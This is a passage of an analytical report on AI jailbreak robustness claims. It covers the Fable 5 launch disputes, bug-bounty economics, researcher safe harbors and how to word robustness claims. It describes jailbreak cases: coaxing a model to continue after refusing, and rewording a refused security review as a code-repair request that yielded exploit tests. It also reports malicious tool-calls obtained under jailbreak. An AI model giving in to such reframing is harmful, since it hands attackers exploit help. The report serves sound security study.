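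The institute could not reliably get the model through a complete long attack and was still working on its method when Fable 5 launched. It warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Anthropic also predicted in the system card, but not in the announcement, that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". One expert working day and night for five days would put in 120 hours, far less than the bounty's total. The two figures don't conflict, because hours from a crowd are less productive than hours from the best attackers. The prediction is easier to check, though, because it specifies the kind of attacker and at least a rough time.

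### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who had entered Anthropic's 2025 demo, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions that shape its behavior.

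Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness nearly all language models share, but that the classifiers run separately and were still working. The company added that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. It had also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

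The model's refusals are distinct from the classifiers, and the launch claim concerned the classifiers, which did not cover psychological manipulation. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which could also explain how another model's answers ended up in the screenshots. But only Anthropic can search its logs, so outsiders cannot check what it says about recent usage.

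Pliny and Anthropic also judged success by different standards. Pliny counted any answer on a restricted subject, while Anthropic required meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Genuine screenshots can show whether the answers met Pliny's standard, but an expert has to judge whether they were useful enough to meet Anthropic's.

### 12 June: the Amazon report and the suspension

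On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

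The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who described the method after Anthropic showed her a copy of the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

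Moussouris argued that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison reproduced. However, she had received the report from one party to the dispute.

Her description also helps explain the government's alarm. To show that a repair works, a test usually has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired code, so the same script can demonstrate an attack. A programmer could fairly call the exchange routine maintenance, but it would be just as fair for an official to say that the model refused a security task and then did much of it when the researchers described it differently.

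### The case for the order and the case against it

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The fullest account of the government's reasons comes second-hand from CNAS, which reports that officials heard from researchers at Amazon and several other companies, who had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department intervened because Anthropic had not promptly repaired the weakness and taken Fable 5 offline. The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner".

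Anthropic's account of the model strengthens the government's case. The company had withheld Mythos 5 from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, then released the same model behind classifiers that it called robust enough for general use. If a reworded request could get past those classifiers within three days of launch, officials had reason to wonder what else could, even without seeing a universal jailbreak.

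Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

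Security researchers made a broader argument in an open letter on 14 June. AI Village, which has organized public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft the letter and signed it. In a separate statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village accepted that determined attackers can get past a model's safeguards. It argued that this is true of every language model, so the government could not consistently require perfect resistance.

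AI Village also thought the suspension would weaken security. Attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster than before, and many independent developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up. Many of those developers are not US citizens, and the suspension affected Americans too. It probably hurt explicit security work less than ordinary coding, because Fable 5 already passed many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

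### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main technical evidence was a comparison with other models. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

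If the tests were sound, an attacker gained nothing from the particular answers in the Amazon report. The tests show less about the technique, because flaws that are publicly known or planted for a test may be easy to find. Finding them can't show whether the same technique would make Fable 5 find something that no weaker model could. A better test would apply the technique to difficult flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, then check whether Fable 5's classifiers let the answers through. Anthropic did not report such a test in its account of the episode.

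The comparison also doesn't show whether the classifiers should have blocked a request. At the start of July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5 should block. The list classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", meaning work that leans toward defense and that the classifiers often block only as a precaution. It classed developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 was supposed to block. The exploit demonstration in the Amazon report therefore belongs in a category that Anthropic meant to block, even though a much weaker model could have written it.

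### 30 June: a new classifier and the end of the controls

Anthropic trained another classifier to recognize the behavior in the Amazon report. The company reported that its safeguards now blocked this specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for all users the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, some of which had regained access after a government decision on 26 June.

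The 99% figure measures resistance to one known method. A new classifier can do very well on the attack it was trained to stop and still miss a variation, as many published defenses did when outsiders re-tested them. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is broadly consistent with Moussouris's argument.

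CAISI, the government's center for AI standards, is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was paraphrasing the researchers, and it did not give the tasks, the hours of testing or the number of successful attacks. If the paraphrase is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the version the government had forced offline. That would suggest the dispute was more about how strong the safeguards needed to be than about how strong they were.

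*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, went further and stated that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post does not support that. It attributes a general judgment of the safeguards to CAISI and gives the figure separately.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, fast notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It opened a HackerOne programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

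### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

In its 30 June post, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but unblocks only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

In June, officials treated a bypass reported by a trusted source as a jailbreak serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic considered the same bypass minor, and its launch claim had concerned only universal jailbreaks. It was therefore true in mid-June both that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

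Anthropic's use of its own categories is open to question. It wrote that it considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. But three weeks earlier it had published the UK institute's finding that a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards got the model to answer offensive cybersecurity questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The institute had also obtained several steps of what it called "malicious agentic tool-calls", harmful actions the model took with software tools. These results sound closer to a narrow harmful jailbreak than to a minor one. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch, but it did not say so.

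Anthropic also defined "universal" in two different ways. The footnote to the launch announcement defined a universal jailbreak as one that makes the safeguards seem absent, while the system card defined it as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". A method that worked on 80% of cyber tasks would meet the system card's definition but probably not the footnote's. No attack known in June clearly met one definition but not the other. If a later one does, Anthropic and its critics could again disagree about whether the claim has failed.

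### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic also proposed a scale for comparing jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
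- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that a trusted finder keeps confidential, or that takes months of specialist work, scores zero.

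The scores are added to give a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a present-day model find Log4Shell. If the prompt were on a public forum and worked on the first try, it would score highly for discoverability and ease of weaponization, but it would still be rated CJS-0 because the other scores don't count when the capability gain is zero. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks.

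The Amazon finding would also be CJS-0 if, as Anthropic maintains, weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale therefore makes the company's main argument from June a general rule. The rule is sensible, since blocking an answer protects nobody if an attacker can get it elsewhere. But the rating depends heavily on what the tester compares. A tester who compares only the answers in a report will find less capability gain than one who asks what else the same technique could unlock.

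Because of the discoverability score, a secret jailbreak is rated more severe once someone publishes it, although neither the model nor the technique has changed. This helps a company decide which problem to fix first, since a public method needs a faster response, but it makes the severity rating less suitable for judging how robust a model is. A universal jailbreak known only to one expert team could score zero for discoverability and low for ease of weaponization, so it might be rated below critical unless Anthropic chose to raise the rating.

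### Criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber welcomed the idea of a common scale but argued that one maintained by the companies whose models it rates would have the same credibility problem as software vendors rating flaws in their own products. The article recommended moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer disclosed being a founding member of that project.

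The involvement of other companies only partly reduces this problem. Amazon is helping with the draft, and it showed by reporting the June bypass that it will report a rival's weakness. But all the large developers would benefit from a scale on which most jailbreaks look unimportant. Anthropic invited criticism when it published its draft. The rule against lowering a provisional level removes one way to play down a finding, but it does not prevent a developer from choosing a low capability score in the first place.

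Resilient Cyber also drew a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's proposal. Many organizations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, though the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The US government has since replaced CVSS as the basis for its agencies' repair deadlines. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

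CNAS proposed a different arrangement on 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced its own. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them. Like Anthropic's draft, the proposal uses four measures. Three of them, "unlocks", "universality" and "diffusion", largely overlap with Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", covers whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long agent task, and has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft.

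Rating depth would have been useful in June, since the UK institute got single answers from Fable 5 within hours but could not reliably get complete long attacks. Government raters would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, but they would have their own difficulties because the same government had imposed the June controls without giving Anthropic written evidence.

### Later versions, to December 2026

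In June Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreaks from a bounty of a stated size. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it wrote instead that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The new wording refers to a published scale, but it may allow for a universal jailbreak that is too hard to find or use to count as critical. In November Anthropic announced "strong" safeguards for Fable 5.2, which is an even vaguer claim.

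The biology safeguards were especially broad from the start. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. Anthropic hoped to narrow the restrictions as soon as possible and planned a separate programme for trusted researchers. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the new model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

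The cybersecurity safeguards changed more. Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic also let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had refused that task in the Amazon researchers' test, so much of what they had needed a jailbreak to obtain was openly available in September.

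## Whether bold claims attract more testing

People attacked Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026. Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak may have provoked some of them, but the model was also new, unusually capable and in the news. Companies usually announce a robustness claim along with a product, and sometimes with a prize, so it is hard to tell which of these attracts attackers. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of the wording of claims. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which the wording itself provoked a public reaction, and from studies of how bug hunters respond to money and novelty.

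### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In autumn 2001 the software company Oracle began advertising its database products with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, said at the Comdex trade show in November that nobody would ever break into Oracle's website. *Oracle Chief Challenges Hackers* (Niccolai, 2001) reports him saying his staff had feared the slogan would "cause every hacker around the world to attack the Oracle sites".

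Oracle's executives all said attacks rose sharply, but gave different figures. The second row below comes from The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers* and the third from Chapman's *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*.

| Speaker | Before the campaign | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison, November 2001 | About 700 attacks a week (implied) | Over 7,000 a week |
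| Mark Jarvis, marketing chief, seven weeks into the campaign | 3,000 attacks a week | 30,000 a week |
| Mary Ann Davidson, security chief, 2003 | 2,000 port scans a week | 30,000 a week |

A port scan only checks which services a machine offers. Jarvis said that most of the attacks tried to exploit holes in Windows NT, which Oracle's web servers did not run. Some of this traffic may have had nothing to do with the slogan, because worms such as Nimda were attacking Microsoft web servers across the internet that autumn. Oracle gave no figures for other companies over the same weeks. The slogan probably attracted attackers, but many of them evidently hadn't checked which operating system Oracle's servers ran.

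David Litchfield, a British security researcher, found much more serious problems. According to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002), he found at least seven vulnerabilities in Oracle's products in autumn 2001, some of which let an outsider run commands on a server. He was developing a commercial scanner that checks Oracle systems for weaknesses, so he had a reason to examine the products regardless of Oracle's advertisements. He told The Register that the slogan didn't bother him.

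The slogan more clearly affected how people presented the findings. Litchfield began his paper, *Hackproofing Oracle Application Server* (2002), by stating that Oracle 9 was breakable "contrary to claims" by Ellison, although he praised the company for passing fourteen independent security evaluations. The Register's *How to hack unbreakable Oracle servers* (2002) counted "scores of attacks" in the paper. The site had noted in its earlier article that Oracle's flaws were no more numerous or severe than those in other major products. Without the slogan, the same flaws might have received much less coverage.

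Davidson replied that "Unbreakable" stood for the fourteen evaluations and Oracle's commitment to security, and was not a literal claim. She argued that the campaign would improve security by forcing Oracle to live up to it and rivals to keep pace. Bruce Schneier answered that the word has a meaning in English, and that a company calling its software unbreakable is lying.

Litchfield was still finding flaws in Oracle's software five years later. In *Gadfly zeroes in on Oracle bugs* (Evers, 2007), he said that he studied databases because they hold an organization's most valuable information. He said that IBM had responded maturely when he reported about 50 bugs, but Oracle had been "combative", so he had become combative too. He also thought that Oracle's customers were smug about security and wanted to take away their "security blanket". He didn't cite the slogan as a motive, but it may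 have contributed to their smugness. In Dark Reading's *Deep Dive With David Litchfield*, he described his move from web servers to databases as a natural progression.

### The "unhackable" Bitfi wallet

Bitfi, a pocket device for storing cryptocurrency, is better evidence that a boast can provoke attacks. On 24 July 2018 John McAfee, an antivirus entrepreneur who promoted the device, tweeted an offer of $100,000 to anyone who could hack it. He called it the "world's first unhackable device" (Reisinger, 2018, *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet*). The manufacturer then offered $250,000 of its own (The Register, 2018).

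On 2 August a Dutch researcher known as OverSoft announced root access (full control of the device's software). The researcher had modified the software, and the wallet still connected to Bitfi's service. The Next Web's *John McAfee’s ‘unhackable’ Bitcoin wallet (allegedly) got hacked* (2018) said this took less than a week, but McAfee's tweet was nine days old by then.

Bitfi did not pay, because its terms required a winner to remove the coins from a wallet, and nobody had done so. Articles linked on Cybergibbons, a security researcher's blog, reported that entrants also had to buy the device and that critics called the bounty a "sham". McAfee insisted in a tweet, reproduced by Sophos, that gaining root access "is not a hack". But someone who can alter a wallet's software before it reaches a buyer might be able to make it record the buyer's passphrase, and a buyer would expect an "unhackable"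 wallet to prevent that.

Later in August, Bitfi warned the researchers, one of them 15 years old, of possible "consequences", according to The Next Web's *Bitfi is threatening the hackers who hacked its ‘unhackable’ crypto-wallet* (2018). At the end of the month, after researchers published evidence of another compromise, the company dropped the word "unhackable" and closed the bounty. Hackread reported that Bitfi called the word "unproductive" and moved its bounty to HackerOne. McAfee still stood by the claim, according to Citi Newsroom.

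OverSoft published a result that could not win the prize, which suggests that money was not the only attraction. The word "unhackable" was probably a large part of the attraction, since security experts had mocked it from the start. But the involvement of McAfee, who was already famous, the prizes and the press coverage all came within days of the word, and nobody can say how much attention the wallet would have received with a quieter launch.

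### How bug hunters respond to money

Economists have measured the effect of prizes more carefully. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's July 2024 increase in rewards, which raised the maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 bugs that 487 people found.

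They expressed the response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in bugs found per month ÷ percentage change in average payment per bug

An elasticity of 0.2 means that a 10% rise in pay goes with about 2% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
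| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |

Bugs in the most sensitive systems increased the most, from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. The elasticity for these bugs was 7.2, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were so few before the change.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but they included a small group who were unusually productive, and returning participants turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report bugs they find by chance and care little about the size of the reward, while a few professionals choose targets based on how much those targets pay.

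The evidence for a rise in high-value bugs is fairly good, because two Google programmes that kept their old rewards showed no significant change. The overall increase is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which had received their own programme and extra publicity in October 2024. The results still suggest that a developer who triples a prize should expect better testers, but not many more of them.

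Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found a similarly weak overall response to pay across many companies. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 from more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020. They think the true figure is higher, because they had no data on how serious each bug was. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners, who want experience and a reputation, respond least to pay and the best hackers respond most. This fits the Google results.

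Their study also includes a rough test of whether fame attracts attention, with a company's Twitter followers as the measure of fame. A company at the 75th percentile received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th, while the typical programme received four. If fame matters so little, the publicity from a bold slogan may not bring in many useful reports either. But the study covered only programmes that had begun by invitation, so a famous name had less chance to attract uninvited researchers. Follower counts also measure long-term fame, which may affect testing differently from a sudden public challenge.

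### Novelty and falling returns

New bounty programmes attract a burst of testing even without a bold claim. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bounties and found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is time since launch. By that formula, the weekly number of discoveries after ten weeks is about 40% of the number after one.

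The decline makes sense for someone who wants to earn money. Within a single programme, the chance that a researcher finds a k-th bug falls faster than the total reward for k bugs rises:

expected payoff ∝ k^(−1.85) × k^(1.40) = k^(−0.45)

At the tenth bug, this gives about 35% of the payoff at the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rises slowly with each further bug, so researchers do better by moving to a new programme when the old one becomes difficult. In the simplest version of the analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

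Sridhar and Ng found that new programmes had no significant effect on existing ones, whereas Maillart and colleagues had found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched. Sridhar and Ng suspect that the earlier estimate confuses cause and effect, because companies may start programmes when existing ones are receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with more reports, so it can't easily explain why Maillart and colleagues found fewer. The difference may come from the data, since public programmes compete for anyone who is interested, while invitation-only ones have a steadier group of testers.

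Both studies found that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. A developer who makes a bold claim at launch is therefore likely to see many attacks followed by a decline, whether or not the claim has any effect. The decline is only weak evidence that the product has become more secure, because some of the testers will have left for something newer.

### Academics and independent jailbreakers

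Academics need results they can publish, and an attack is easier to publish if other researchers have heard of the defense it breaks. Prizes can conflict with this need, as when Felten's team gave up the Secure Digital Music Initiative's prize money to keep the right to publish.

An academic claim sometimes directly determines whether anyone tests it. The 2018 re-tests of ICLR defenses excluded one defense because it claimed only black-box robustness. The exclusion depended on the kind of attacker named in the claim, not on how boldly the claim was worded.

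Access seems to do more than bold claims to attract testing of commercial AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that outside research was concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers could download Llama and attack it on their own machines without risking a company closing their accounts. OpenAI's models were capable, easy to query and used by millions of people, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues based this account on their own and their peers' experience rather than a systematic count, and it predates current models.

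Much less research exists on people who jailbreak models outside universities and companies. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary bug hunters. Wang and colleagues cite a survey, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), as finding that rewards were among the most important motives. Sridhar and Ng also point to reputation and altruism. Jailbreakers such as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots soon after Fable 5's launch, gain attention by being early, so they have a reason to attack any famous new model. A claim that nobody has broken the model makes a successful jailbreak more newsworthy.

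### Attacking what the claim names

A claim can also influence what people attack. Ellison boasted about Oracle's own website, which experts maintained, and people attacked it thousands of times a week. Litchfield examined the software that customers installed, including its easily guessed default passwords. Even if the website survived every attack, a customer's server could still be unsafe.

Bitfi's criterion was even narrower because it counted only stolen coins. Someone who wanted the $250,000 therefore had no reason to look for ways to tamper with a wallet before its sale.

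Google's reward increase shows how much a stated priority can shift people's efforts. As reports of bugs in the most sensitive systems became more common, the share in systems two levels down fell from roughly 29% of all bugs to 14%. Their number also fell, even though the total rose. Google presumably welcomed this, since it had raised the rewards to get more reports of serious bugs. But if a company chose the wrong priority, testers would shift away from whatever it left out in the same way.

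AI companies' bounties carry this risk. A tester paid for a universal jailbreak on biology questions has no reason to report dangerous medical advice, so a lack of such reports is almost no evidence about how common that failure is.

Fear of punishment can also affect which attacks testers choose. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks because they were unsure how companies would react. For instance, some worked on text instead of more provocative images or a model's use of tools.

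### Bans, secrecy and legal risk

Companies that make bold claims have sometimes discouraged people from checking them. SDMI's lawyers threatened the researchers it had invited, and Bitfi threatened the people who broke its wallet. In 2015 Oracle's security chief told customers that the company would not credit anyone who found flaws by taking its software apart, because it could hardly say "thank you for breaking the license agreement" (Fortune, 2015). Fortune warned that researchers would continue anyway and might sell what they found.

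Such risks do lead researchers to withhold findings. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne, in which nearly a quarter said they had withheld a vulnerability for fear of legal liability because the company had no policy for accepting reports. HackerOne sells programmes for accepting such reports, so it has an interest in the result, but the respondents were describing their own decisions.

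AI companies can also restrict testing by suspending accounts, which most users need. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading developers prohibited jailbreaking, even for research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which suspended accounts most often. One artist who showed that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images had to pay for new accounts after repeated suspensions. Researchers could also face lawsuits under US laws against unauthorized computer access and bypassing copy protection.

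The paper proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue these researchers. A technical safe harbor is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

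A criminal can also claim to be doing research, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. They insist that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. However, a promise not to sue would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, and companies rely partly on account bans to stop real attackers. Researchers exempt from bans would also be testing a weaker system than the one criminals face, so they would need to state the exemption when reporting their results.

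OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then made the case for such protection to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version of the legal promise in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only the adopting company's own systems. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, which the technical safe harbor was meant to address.

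US criminal law was also unclear. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. At that time, OpenAI still selected its outside red-teamers by application. Anthropic asked researchers not to tell anyone else about a vulnerability until it notified them, though it said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

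Companies differ in how strictly they enforce their rules, so the number of published jailbreaks is a poor way to compare their models. A model may have few published jailbreaks because its safeguards are strong, or because its developer bans researchers quickly or requires secrecy, as OpenAI does in its private biology bounties.

### Why the known failures give no failure rate

After Oracle's campaign began, Mike Rasmussen, an analyst at Giga Information Group, warned companies against publicly challenging hackers. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* quotes him as saying that "a fair number of these attempts" end in embarrassment for the vendor. He may have been right, but an analyst is much more likely to hear about the attempts that end that way.

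A hypothetical example shows how misleading the known cases can be. Suppose companies make 100 bold claims and 900 modest ones, and half of each kind would fail a serious test. Suppose also that testers and journalists prefer the bold claims.

| | Bold claims | Modest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 | 900 |
| Would fail a serious test | 50 | 450 |
| Tested | 80 | 90 |
| Broken | 40 | 45 |
| Break reported | 36 | 9 |

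Bold claims make up only a tenth of all claims but 80% of reported failures, even though bold and modest claims both have a true failure rate of 50%. Dividing reported failures by claims made would give a failure rate of 36% for bold claims and 1% for modest ones.

Oracle's and Bitfi's claims are well known because they failed publicly, so they can't show how often such claims fail. This bias could also hide a real difference in reliability between bold claims and others. Bold claims may be less reliable if careless companies are more inclined to boast, or more reliable if companies boast only after thorough testing. To find out, researchers would have to list claims before knowing the results, test a random sample of them equally hard, and publish both failed and successful attacks.

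An experiment could measure the effect of wording directly. Gray Swan's contests already give models false names, so organizers could show different entrants different descriptions of the same model. One group might read that 200 people had tried and failed to break it, and another only that 200 people had tested it. Neither group would be deceived if both statements were true. The organizers could then compare how many people in each group chose that model, how long they spent on it, what they tried and how soon they broke it. But everyone in such a contest has already decided to attack something, so the experiment could not measure how many people a bold claim attracts who would not otherwise have tested any model.

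## How to word a robustness claim

A developer has little control over who attacks its model or how hard they try, but it chooses how to word its claim. The wording determines which attacks would disprove the claim and how much a reader can learn from a failed attack.

### What the published advice asks for

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* asks developers of image classifiers for "specific, testable claims", such as a stated accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change each pixel by a stated amount. Because researchers use labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" differently, the paper lists what a developer might reveal or keep secret:

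- the model's architecture and weights
- the training algorithm and data
- the random values a defense uses, or only their distribution
- whether an attacker can query the model, and whether the replies include scores or only the top answer

Outsiders also need access to the system to test a claim about it. Only four of the nine defenses in the study had complete public code at the time.

Carlini and colleagues also want developers to state the attacker's goal. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so a claim about all errors would be too broad. If a defense is meant for security, they want the threat model to describe a realistic attacker. They also ask developers to report every attack they tried, with its settings, and to release the same model they tested.

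The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* applies similar ideas to commercial models in five steps. A developer first turns a rule for users into a requirement for its safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. Ideally, the requirement also describes the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular retests. Finally, it writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The institute wants outsiders to produce or assess some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing the justification, with parts removed if necessary. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example of a safety case, a structured argument that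 a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The two academic guides assume an attacker with unlimited patience, but a claim based on human testing must also state how much effort the testers made. Adding this requirement to those in the guides gives a complete claim eight parts: the system version, the attacker, the harm, the effort, the result, the known failures, the date, and a finding that would refute the claim.

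### Claims in recent release documents

OpenAI described the robustness of GPT-6 Astra in three documents within three days. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, states that "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests" in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" but gives no jailbreak figures.

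OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same day, is much more specific. OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. It used a fixed set of attack prompts written by other models, half of them by an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. The results include 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted it as successful for a budget of n attempts only if all n attempts failed.

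The card also explains why such comparisons favor a new model. The attacking models were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse on the fixed set of prompts. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity test the same way, part of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from the choice of prompts.

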